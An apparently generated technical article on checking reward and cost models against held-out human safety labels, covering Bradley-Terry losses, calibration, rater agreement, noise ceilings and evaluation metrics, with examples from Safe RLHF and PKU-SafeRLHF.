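# Checking reward and cost models against human safety labels before using them to score policies

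## What reward and cost models measure, and what has to be checked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's reply and returns one number for how helpful the reply is. A cost model returns one number for how harmful the reply is. Both learn from human judgements. Developers first built them for training, where a language model produces far more replies than people could read, but developers can also use them to compare finished models without anyone reading the replies. They give two versions of a language model the same prompts, score the replies with the reward and cost models, and compare the averages. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the scores agree with the judgements people would have made. Measuring that agreement requires human labels that were not used to train the reward and cost models.

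In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. A language model's actions are its replies, so each trained version of the model is a policy. A reward or cost model used to measure policies rather than train them is an evaluator.

### Preference pairs and safety labels

Reward and cost models use human judgements in two forms. A preference pair consists of two replies to one prompt, with a verdict on which is more helpful or which is more harmful. A safety label marks a single reply as safe or unsafe.

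For *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both safety labels and rankings from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six replies, and k replies make k(k−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt supplied between 3 and 15 comparisons. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one reply refuses while the other gives advice. The advice is ranked higher for helpfulness but labelled unsafe, while the refusal is ranked higher for harmlessness and labelled safe.

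A comparison of two replies shows which is safer, but not whether either is safe. Both can be unsafe with one plainly worse, or both can be harmless with one slightly more careful. Safety labels distinguish these two cases but don't rank the replies within each.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the two losses

To turn comparisons into scores, most work on reward models relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two replies A and B to a prompt x, with reward R:

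P(A preferred to B) = σ( R(x, A) − R(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, a lead of 2 gives 88 percent and a lead of 4 gives 98 percent.

Training runs this in reverse. The human choices are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure adjusts the network until the choices that people made become as probable as possible. Dai and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with one that has a single output. Write y⁺ for the reply that the annotator found more helpful and y⁻ for the other, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is then

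L_R = −E[ log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ) ]

The cost model C uses the harmfulness comparisons, and here y⁺ is the more harmful reply of the two, so that a higher score means more harm. Each reply also has a label s, equal to +1 if people judged it unsafe and −1 if they judged it safe. The loss has the same pairwise part and a second part for the labels:

L_C = −E[ log σ( C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻) ) ] − E[ log σ( s⁺ · C(x, y⁺) ) + log σ( s⁻ · C(x, y⁻) ) ]

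where s⁺ and s⁻ are the labels of y⁺ and y⁻. The label part is small when unsafe replies have positive costs and safe replies have negative ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper from the same research group, already used this sign convention, and it listed the cost model's accuracy on signs separately from its accuracy on preferences.

Dai and colleagues showed that each safety label also works as a comparison, between the labelled reply y and a hypothetical reply y⁰ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. If y is unsafe, it is more harmful than y⁰, and the Bradley-Terry probability of that verdict is σ( C(x, y) − 0 ) = σ( C(x, y) ). If y is safe, y⁰ is the more harmful reply, with probability σ( 0 − C(x, y) ) = σ( −C(x, y) ). Both expressions equal σ( s · C(x, y) ), the label term in the loss.

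*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later dataset from the same university, gives a cost loss that contains only the label terms, although its text describes them as an addition to the pairwise loss. The difference matters to anyone who uses a cost model someone else trained, because a network trained on labels alone is an ordinary safety classifier and has not been trained to rank two unsafe replies.

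### Why a reward score has no natural zero

The table shows the losses, calculated with natural logarithms, for two replies to one prompt with scores of +1 and −1, before and after adding 5 to both scores. The scores are costs, and the higher-scoring reply is labelled unsafe and the other safe.

| | Original scores | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the more harmful reply (unsafe) | +1 | +6 |
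| Score of the less harmful reply (safe) | −1 | +4 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label loss for the unsafe reply | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Label loss for the safe reply | 0.31 | 4.02 |
| Total loss for a cost model | 0.75 | 4.15 |

A reward model is trained only on the loss in the pairwise row, which is the same in both columns, so nothing in the human data favours scores of +1 and −1 over +6 and +4, or over 1,001 and 999. *Poolwise* (2026) states that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves the Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but can arbitrarily change comparisons between replies to different prompts. A reward of 3 on a cooking question and a reward of 1 on a tax question therefore do not show that the cooking answer was more helpful.

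If two policies answer the same prompts, the unknown constant in the reward for each prompt cancels when one policy's score is subtracted from the other's. If they answer different prompts, the constants remain and can create a difference in score between equally good policies. A fixed pass mark for reward fails for the same reason, even with a single policy.

In a cost model, the label part of the loss penalizes shifts in the scores. In the example, adding 5 moves a safe reply to +4, on the unsafe side of zero, and raises the total loss more than fivefold. This penalty is meant to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, but it only discourages errors. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the pairwise part of the loss can outweigh the label part and push a safe reply above zero.

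To stabilise training, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the square of every score, with a weight of zero in their first round and 0.01 in the next two. This gives reward scores a preferred level, but the level has no human meaning. If the network could freely shift the scores for each prompt, the penalty would be smallest when the scores for that prompt's replies averaged zero, whether the replies were all excellent or all useless.

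### Training signal and measuring instrument

Safe RLHF first used the reward and cost models as a training signal, to raise a policy's average reward while keeping its cost down. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every reply have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward. It grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when the average falls below it. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

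A limit on average cost is a reasonable way to steer a policy but a poor way to report its safety. Suppose one policy gives ten replies, eight with a cost of −5 and two with a cost of +3. Its average is −3.4, which satisfies the stricter limit, but if the signs are right, a fifth of its replies are unsafe. A second policy gives ten replies with a cost of −1 each. It misses the limit, although none of its replies is unsafe. Ranking by average cost would therefore favor the first policy, even though it gives unsafe replies more often.

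Some errors in a cost model are also acceptable in training but not in evaluation. During training, a score has to push the policy in a useful direction from its current state, and if there are several rounds, the next batch of human labels can correct the last cost model's errors. In evaluation, the score goes straight into a comparison, and no later round corrects it. The two uses can even favour different designs. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier and trained a policy against that, harmlessness improved far less, according to win rates judged by GPT-4. A classifier can be good at sorting replies into safe and unsafe and still be a weak guide for training. Some cost models that work well in training are likely to measure poorly, so success in training is weak evidence that a cost model measures accurately.

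Safe RLHF ran for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, and producing the policies Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round had its own reward model and cost model, fitted to that round's data, so scores from different rounds' models would not have been comparable. To compare the policies, Dai and colleagues trained a separate "unified" reward model and cost model on evenly balanced preference data from all three rounds. This pair gave them a fast way to score new policies under the same criteria. They could not have used it to train the Beaver policies, because the data arrived round by round and they needed each intermediate policy for red-teaming, which meant finding prompts that still drew harmful replies from it.

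They then scored Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver policies on the same evaluation prompts. The set combined prompts they had written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Alpaca-7B's replies were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. The first round of training moved the replies towards lower cost, the second reduced the number above zero, and the third raised reward while most replies stayed below zero. Because all four policies answered the same prompts, the constants that affect reward scores cancel in this comparison.

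This design has several strengths, including a fixed pair of evaluators, data from every stage, and common prompts. But the evaluators are only partly separate from training, because the unified models learned from the same pool of human judgements as the models that shaped the policies. Dai and colleagues called human evaluation the "gold standard" and presented the unified models as a response to the time and money it requires. They reported test accuracies for the unified pair and also had people judge the policies directly. A year later, Ji and colleagues took the same approach, scoring a wide range of open and commercial models with a reward model and a cost model, again with human evaluation as the standard to meet.

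### Four meanings of calibration

Calibration ordinarily means comparing an instrument with a trusted standard. For reward and cost models, the word covers several different comparisons, so readers need to know which one was made to interpret a claim of good calibration. Ji and colleagues, for instance, describe their cost score as "well-calibrated" because it follows annotators' safety grades and crosses zero between the grades that count as unsafe and those that count as safe. This is evidence that the order of the scores and the zero point are right, but not that a given score corresponds to a given probability of harm, which is what a statistician would take the word to mean.

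The least demanding check is whether the model ranks two replies to a prompt as people did: a reward model should give the higher score to the reply they found more helpful, and a cost model to the one they found more harmful. Held-out preference pairs, whose prompts and replies nobody used to train or tune the model, are enough for this check. If a reward model is trained on pairs without labels, its training data contain information only about this ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and calls for checking its held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour before relying on it, rather than reading the raw score.

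For a cost model, one can also check whether the zero point matches human labels, meaning that the replies scored above zero are the ones people call unsafe. A model can rank replies correctly and still fail this check. In the table above, the shifted scores of +6 and +4 rank the two replies correctly but put both on the unsafe side. In the conference version of their paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons alone. On the test set, it predicted 69.5 percent of preferences but only 55.4 percent of safety labels, and its scores for safe and unsafe replies overlapped so heavily that no other threshold would have worked either. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would produce this kind of overlap, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

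A stricter check is whether a cost score C corresponds to a probability of harm. The label term of the loss treats σ(C) as the probability that people would call the reply unsafe, so about 88 percent of replies with a cost of 2 should be labeled unsafe. That figure needs checking because the same score also has to fit the pairs, and a new policy's replies may be unlike the training replies. A model can have the correct zero point and still give the wrong probabilities. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the order and signs unchanged, but a reply that scored 0.2, which meant 55 percent, now scores 2, which means 88 percent. A reward score on its own does not correspond to any probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises a separate calibration step wherever a system has to act on a confidence level, such as when it blocks replies that are too likely to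 do harm.

A developer usually wants to know whether the difference between two policies' scores matches the difference people would find. On the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful and 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. An evaluator would have to reproduce the gap of about 51 percentage points between these harm rates.

A cost model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated on a mixed set of replies and still misstate the difference between policies. Suppose two policies contribute equal numbers of replies to a held-out set, people find 70 percent of one policy's replies unsafe and 30 percent of the other's, and the cost model gives every reply a score of zero, which corresponds to a 50 percent probability of being unsafe. Half of the set is unsafe, so the probabilities are calibrated, but the scores show no difference between policies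 whose unsafe rates differ by 40 percentage points. Real cost models do not give every reply the same score, but a milder version of this error can arise whenever policies differ in style. Dai and colleagues found that red-teaming drew replies from Beaver-v1 that declined to answer and then supplied the harmful information anyway. A cost model that gives too much weight to the wording of a refusal would score such a policy as safer than it is. Averaging over more replies would not remove these errors, because they would fall mainly on one of the policies being compared.

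## Collecting held-out human labels and finding how far people agree

Developers can take held-out human labels from a public dataset, collect their own, or do both. The labels are more useful for checking an evaluator when the labelled replies resemble those it will score and when the labellers agree with one another.

### Splitting by prompt

Holding out a random tenth of the preference pairs leaks training data into the test set, because each reply appears in several pairs. In Safe RLHF, a prompt with six replies supplied 15 pairs, and each reply appeared in five of them. With a random tenth of those pairs held out, there is a more than 99.9 percent chance that both replies in a test pair also appear in training pairs. With three replies per prompt, the chance is still 81 percent. The human verdict on a test pair may even follow from the training pairs. If people ranked reply A above C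 and C above B, they ranked A above B.

Splitting by prompt avoids this because it keeps all of a prompt's replies, pairs and labels on the same side. Variants of a prompt should also stay together. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset contains such variants because Ji and colleagues had language models write harmful questions in sets of three, from minor to severe, and then had a model lengthen questions by adding an invented reason for asking. Datasets can also overlap. Dai and colleagues took most of their prompts from BeaverTails and from red-teaming data that Anthropic released in 2022, so BeaverTails is not a clean test for their cost models unless someone first removes the shared prompts.

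Fifteen pairs from one prompt also carry less information than fifteen from different prompts, since one odd prompt can affect them all. Margins of error should therefore be calculated with each prompt's data as a unit. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, calculates its intervals this way, grouping all replies about the same harmful behaviour.

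### Choosing the replies

The set should include replies from the policies that the evaluator will score, because a cost model can misjudge one policy's style and not another's. If those policies are fairly safe, a random sample will contain few unsafe replies. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1.5 to 3.1 percent of replies from four Qwen and Llama models were harmful. At the lower rate, a thousand random replies would include about 15 unsafe ones, too few to usefully estimate the cost model's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies it detects.

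Developers can deal with this by oversampling prompts that tend to produce harmful replies, recording the oversampling rate, and reweighting the results. They shouldn't choose the extra replies only by the evaluator's own scores, because human readers would then seldom see the replies it wrongly scores as safe, and the estimate of its sensitivity would be too high.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* offers a workable sampling plan for comparing many systems. Its 185 audited replies came from 36 combinations of model and experimental configuration, with five or six drawn at random from each. The annotators saw the original request, the full reply and the rubric, but not the model's name, the configuration or the automatic judges' labels. Hiding the name kept a model's reputation from influencing the verdict.

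The set should deliberately include harmless replies that contain alarming words. An explanation of how to kill a frozen computer program is safe, but a cost model that reacts to the word "kill" may score it as unsafe. XSTest, a public collection built to expose this error, mixes harmless uses of alarming words with harmful requests. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of safety classifiers on 180 XSTest items. One of them, xGuard, caught 96 percent of the unsafe items but classified only 67 percent of all items correctly, so nearly all of its errors were harmless items that it flagged. It would have scored well on a test set made up mostly of unsafe replies. The set should also include replies that begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful information, like those that red-teaming drew from Beaver-v1.

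The held-out set should include both safety labels and comparisons for each prompt, since neither can replace the other. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and both replies recommend emails that trick staff into giving access. Annotators labelled both replies unsafe and their harm severe, but judged the first reply more harmful and more helpful than the second.

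### PKU-SafeRLHF as a source of labels

PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) is a common starting point because it is public, large, and contains both kinds of verdict. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference records, some with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and others with one combined verdict. Each unsafe pair is labelled with one or more of 19 harm categories, from privacy violation to animal abuse, and one of three severity levels. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm calls for professional or government intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

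All the replies come from three small Alpaca-style models, which Ji and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama base models of seven or eight billion parameters on a public set of 52,000 instructions. They avoided chat models and larger models, partly so that other researchers could afford to repeat the training. An evaluator that agrees with people on these replies may do worse on the longer and more careful replies of a current model, so a developer scoring such a model needs to add labelled replies from it.

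The pairs may also be easy to rank because of how they were built. For each first reply, Ji and colleagues generated ten candidates for the second, kept the three least similar to the first, and picked one at random from those that were not garbled. Two ordinary replies from one policy would usually be more alike, so ranking accuracy is likely to be higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on pairs built without this selection.

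People and GPT-4 produced the labels together. Ji and colleagues had found that human annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 recommend labels for each question-answer pair and explain its reasons. Annotators read this analysis alongside the reply before choosing a label. GPT-4 also inspected 20 percent of the finished data, and batches with a pass rate below 80 percent went back for relabeling. A human quality team then checked a tenth of the remaining data, and researchers checked another 5 to 10 percent, both with a threshold of 85 percent.

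This procedure probably made the labels more consistent, but it also weakens any claim that an evaluator "agrees with humans" on this dataset. The labelers read GPT-4's recommendations first, and batches that differed too much from those recommendations did not pass. Where the labels repeat GPT-4's mistakes, an evaluator that makes the same mistakes would be scored as correct. A developer can estimate the size of this effect by having people relabel a random sample without seeing any recommendations.

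Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3 percent of judgements, with the quality team on 85.1 percent, with project managers on 84.9 percent and with researchers on 83.8 percent. Project managers and researchers agreed with each other most often, on 88.2 percent. The paper doesn't report how often two crowdworkers agree when they label the same reply independently, which is needed to work out how well an evaluator could do against a single crowdworker's labels.

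### Judging the reply and not the prompt

In PKU-SafeRLHF, a reply can count as safe even if the question is dangerous. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb is safe. This is the right rule for scoring policies, since the policy controls only the reply.

Prompt labels are a poor substitute for labels on the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people judged 1,050 prompts together with their replies. The existing prompt labels matched the first person's judgments 61 percent of the time and the second's 57 percent. Most mismatches were prompts labelled malicious that had received a safe reply.

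Annotators can find it hard to ignore the question, and even the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines are inconsistent about this. In a worked example about protesting against a government, the harms listed for both replies include one that comes "only from the query".

The rule also doesn't say how harmful a reply must be to count as unsafe. One example of an unsafe reply in the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines is a plain list of swear words that the user asked for, which many developers would call safe. Suleymanov and colleagues examined the effect of applying a written policy strictly. In their CourtGuard system, one language-model agent argues that a reply breaks the policy, another defends the reply, and a third decides. The policy documents included a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which prohibits replies that enable, encourage or endorse certain crimes.

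A review of cases where CourtGuard disagreed with a dataset's human labels found replies that were labelled safe but broke the policy. One recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. Another cheerfully offered to help with a fake news article meant to cause panic. Both came from JailJudge, a benchmark of attempts to get around safety training. Under the MLCommons standard, the offer to help is a violation because it endorses the crime, but an annotator looking for usable instructions might label it safe.

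On a sample of 180 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, four versions of CourtGuard matched the dataset's labels between 89 and 92 percent of the time, so each disagreed with the labels on roughly 14 to 20 items. Some of these disagreements may be labelling errors, but CourtGuard also makes mistakes, and two policies can give different verdicts on the same reply without either being wrong. A developer should therefore write down the safety rule before collecting labels, and have people relabel any borrowed data that was labelled under a different rule.

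### How far raters agree

Dai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed on 69.00 percent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 percent of safety judgements when they judged the two separately. When they gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65 percent. Separate questions are therefore somewhat more reliable, but none of these figures is high, since two people choosing between two replies at random would agree half the time.

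Poor screening probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' low agreement. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test, which required 90 percent accuracy against the researchers' answer key. The researchers also accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of a sample from it. Two raters who were each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82 percent of two-way choices, far more than the crowdworkers did. One likely reason for the gap is that approving someone else's verdict is easier than reaching the same verdict alone. Approval rates therefore can't replace independent labels.

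Percentages are also hard to compare across datasets, because raters agree more often by chance when nearly all replies deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when people usually agree, if most labels fall into one class. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label replies to jailbreak attacks. The three were unanimous on 92 percent of replies to an attack called DAN and on 83 percent of replies to another called AutoDAN, but a version of kappa for several raters was lower for DAN (0.53) than for AutoDAN (0.77). If all three labelled every reply, these figures imply that about 94 percent of the DAN labels fell into one class, while the AutoDAN labels were split about evenly.

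Recent studies of safety labels report kappas from about 0.2 to nearly 1, and much of the difference seems to come from how well the rubric covers the cases. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two annotators using a fixed rubric agreed on 182 of 183 unsafe labels (kappa 0.96) after two uncertain ratings were excluded. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), on medical language models, reports 82.8 percent agreement on whether a reply was harmful but a kappa of 0.22. Nearly all the disagreements concerned unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to an emergency. One rater looked for harmful content and found none, while the other considered it harmful to leave a person in danger without usable guidance. Adding more raters would not have settled this, because the rubric did not specify which kind of harm to judge. The raters still agreed that a frontier model did far better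 than the smaller models, so disagreement about what counts as harm need not change a comparison between models whose performance differs widely.

People can also disagree because a harm is subtle. For *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, raters judged 525 prompt-reply pairs and disagreed on 143, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was lowest on replies that expressed pity. A fifth rater then labelled 57 of the 143 disputed pairs harmful, which raised the harm rate from 17.5 percent on the agreed pairs to 23.6 percent on all pairs. Discarding the disputed pairs would have understated the harm and left only the easier cases for testing an evaluator.

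A high rate of changed labels can also result from how people chose the items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled a set of prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, 27.5 percent of those prompts received a different safe-or-unsafe label. The set came from cases where a strong safety classifier had disagreed with the original labels. Such cases include borderline and mislabelled prompts, so the error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower. These labels were also for prompts, and the level of agreement may be different for replies.

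Agreement can depend on which model wrote the replies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies from four models on a five-point scale of harm. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.80 overall, 0.82 for GPT-4o, but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The lower figure may partly reflect a narrower range of replies, as with DAN. An overall figure can still hide much less reliable human labels for one policy, so several people should independently label some of each policy's replies.

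### The noise ceiling

When people disagree, even a perfect evaluator will not match all of their labels, and the highest score it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Dai and colleagues did not calculate this ceiling, but their agreement figures give an estimate under simple assumptions.

Suppose that each judgement has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every rater is right with probability p, and that raters err independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement a is

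a = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying by two and subtracting one gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². For raters who do better than chance, it follows that

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A perfect evaluator matches a single rater's label whenever that rater is right, which happens with probability p. If several people label each item and the majority verdict becomes the label, the ceiling on agreement rises, because a majority is wrong less often than one person. With three raters, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

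| Judgement in Safe RLHF | Agreement between two raters | Ceiling with single labels | Ceiling with a majority of three | Ceiling with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Safety | 66.53% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| One combined preference | 61.65% | 74% | 83% | 89% |

Noisy labels lower the scores of imperfect evaluators too. If an evaluator gives the correct safety verdict 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the raters', it will match about 73 percent of single labels. A score in the seventies can therefore come from a good evaluator with noisy labels or a mediocre evaluator with clean ones. Telling these cases apart requires repeated labels on at least part of the set.

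The 79 percent ceiling for safety seems more likely to apply to harmlessness rankings than to safety labels. Crowdworkers gave both, and Dai and colleagues don't state which the 66.53 percent agreement covers. But their unified cost model matched about 86 percent of the safety labels, which would be impossible under these assumptions if 79 percent were the ceiling for labels.

The assumption of independent errors often fails because raters who learn from the same guidelines can make the same mistakes, which makes them agree more often than their accuracy would predict. An evaluator trained on their labels can learn those mistakes too and match more of the labels than a perfect evaluator would. A score above the estimated ceiling therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator is more accurate than people.

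Items also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the pairs are obvious and that raters choose at random on the other half. They will agree on 75 percent of pairs, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85 percent. The true ceiling is 75 percent, because no evaluator can predict the random choices. Majority voting would not raise it, however many people voted. As long as errors are independent, the table's ceilings for single labels are therefore upper limits, and the gains from majority voting may be smaller than they appear. Labels from three or more people on the same items show how much of the disagreement is concentrated on a few hard cases.

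Finally, raters may differ in how readily they call something harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the two annotators agreed on 92.57 percent of the 1,050 exchanges, but the first marked 161 as harmful and the second only 103. These totals imply that both marked 93 exchanges, the first alone marked 68 and the second alone marked 10. If the second annotator were an evaluator and the first supplied the labels, the evaluator would have an accuracy of 93 percent and a specificity (the share of safe replies it recognises as safe) of 99 percent, but a sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies it catches) of only 58 percent. With the roles reversed, sensitivity would be 90 percent. The estimated harm rate would be 15.3 percent using the first annotator's labels and 9.8 percent using the second's. Human agreement can therefore set a high ceiling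 for overall accuracy but a much lower one for detecting unsafe replies, so developers need to work out the two separately.

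## Measuring agreement with human verdicts

A developer measures agreement by scoring the held-out replies with the evaluator and comparing the scores with the human verdicts. It is worth first checking that the evaluator runs as its makers intended, because a wrong input format, a wrong checkpoint (a saved version of the network) or a reversed sign can produce plausible numbers without an error message.

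### Checking the template, checkpoint and sign

A cost model is trained on text in a fixed layout, called a template, and may score text in other layouts incorrectly. The template for the Safe RLHF models has a phrase that opens the conversation, then markers for the user's turn and the assistant's turn. According to a copy of a related model card in PaddleNLP's *alpaca-7b-reproduced*, this family's template differs from the original Alpaca's, so a developer who reuses the original would give the cost model text in the wrong format.

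The choice of checkpoint also matters. Ecosyste.ms, a software index with a copy of the project's description, lists four Safe RLHF cost models, one for each of the three rounds and a unified one.

Running an example with a known score tests the template, checkpoint and code together. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the card for the unified model, gives an example in which a user says hello and the assistant offers help. The exchange scores −7.66, far on the safe side. The network returns a number at each of the example's 28 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only the last is the score. The second number is +0.83, so a program that reads the wrong position can get the wrong sign.

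The card loads the network with the team's own software. Developers more often use a general-purpose classifier class from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that many reward models built this way output several classes instead of the single number a reward model should output. It also describes numerical discrepancies in Llama and similar models, which 32-bit arithmetic helps avoid.

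The sign is easy to reverse because the winner in preference data is usually the better reply, whereas in Safe RLHF's harm data it is the more harmful one. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which a safe reply has a cost score of −0.916 and an unsafe one 2.609. Both signs and the order are correct, but their formula treats the safe reply as the winner. The table shows the resulting losses, recalculated from those two scores.

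| Part of the loss | Unsafe reply as winner (original convention) | Safe reply as winner (swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.03 | 3.55 |
| Labels, both replies together | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Total | 0.44 | 3.96 |

Pandit and colleagues report a ranking loss of 11.736 and a total of 12.212, but these values don't follow from their scores. They conclude that the Safe RLHF loss heavily penalizes a model that already ranks the replies correctly. In the original convention that penalty is only 0.03, so the example shows the effect of the swap, not a flaw in the loss.

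Training with the swap would do lasting damage. Take a pair with one safe and one unsafe reply, and give them costs of −c and c. The swapped loss is then

log(1 + e^(2c)) + 2 log(1 + e^(−c))

Its slope is 2σ(2c) − 2σ(−c), which is zero only at c = 0. The ranking part pulls the scores together while the label part pushes them apart, and the two balance when both replies are on the boundary.

If the swap occurs only in evaluation, it is easier to spot because a ranking accuracy of 70 percent becomes 30 percent. Accuracy well below 50 percent nearly always means that something is reversed.

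### The measures and what each one hides

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs that the evaluator orders as people did. It doesn't measure the zero point or the size of the gap between scores, and it combines easy and hard comparisons. Suppose 40 percent of pairs contain one safe and one unsafe reply, and people always rank the unsafe one as more harmful. A model that separates safe from unsafe perfectly but orders all other pairs at random would reach about 70 percent. Another model could reach the same figure by being moderately accurate on every kind of pair. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, pairs of safe replies and pairs of unsafe replies would distinguish the two models.

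A cost model flags a reply as unsafe if it scores the reply above zero, and passes it otherwise. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because a model that flags every reply has 100 percent sensitivity and one that passes every reply has 100 percent specificity.

Plain accuracy, the share of all replies classified correctly, depends heavily on the mix of replies. People judged 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's replies harmful, so a model that passed every one of them would be 97.55 percent accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging sensitivity and specificity:

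balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 50 percent for any model whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels. A related measure, J, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it is 0 for such a model and 1 for a perfect one. Neither measure distinguishes false alarms from missed harm. A model with 95 percent sensitivity and 65 percent specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with 65 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, but the first flags 35 percent of safe cases as harmful, while the second misses 35 percent of harmful cases.

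Cohen's kappa can also measure how well an evaluator agrees with people. Like plain accuracy, it depends on the share of unsafe replies in the test set, so kappas from test sets with different shares aren't directly comparable.

Unlike the measures for safety labels described so far, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply has a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three unsafe replies have costs of 4, 1 and −1, and two safe ones have costs of −0.5 and −3. The unsafe reply has the higher cost in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Subtracting 5 from every cost leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though all three unsafe replies now have negative costs and are classified as safe. AUROC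 also compares replies to different prompts, so it is unsuitable for a reward model whose scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

### The accuracies Safe RLHF reported in 2023

Dai and colleagues reported ranking accuracy for their reward and cost models and plain accuracy for the cost models' safety verdicts.

| Models from | Helpfulness pairs ranked correctly (reward model) | Harmfulness pairs ranked correctly (cost model) | Safety labels matched (cost model) |
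|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 78.13% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 75.73% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 77.32% | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| All rounds (unified) | 73.95% | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The ranking accuracies are respectable, given that noise in single human labels caps accuracy at roughly 80 percent. The unified models ranked replies less accurately than the models from any single round, perhaps because they had to cover replies from several policies.

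Safety classification accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round. Red-teaming began in the second round and probably made the later test data harder, so it is difficult to tell whether the later cost models were worse. The published table has no margins of error.

It also leaves out sensitivity and specificity, so a developer cannot tell from it how often the unified cost model flags safe replies. If half of the test replies were unsafe, an accuracy of 85.83 percent would be compatible with any specificity between 72 and 100 percent.

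### A cost model that flagged nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues later tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 replies from what they call the Safe-RLHF test split. The dataset labels 534 of these replies unsafe and 466 safe. The researchers compared this model with the cost model from their own method, CS-RLHF (Certifiable Safe RLHF). Their model is a classifier that learns only from safety labels, and they trained it for this test on the matching training split. The counts below are theirs, and the measures are calculated from those counts.

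| | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies flagged | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| Safe replies passed | 44 of 466 | 444 of 466 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 98.5% |
| Specificity | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy | 57.8% | 97.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54.7% | 96.9% |
| J | 0.09 | 0.94 |
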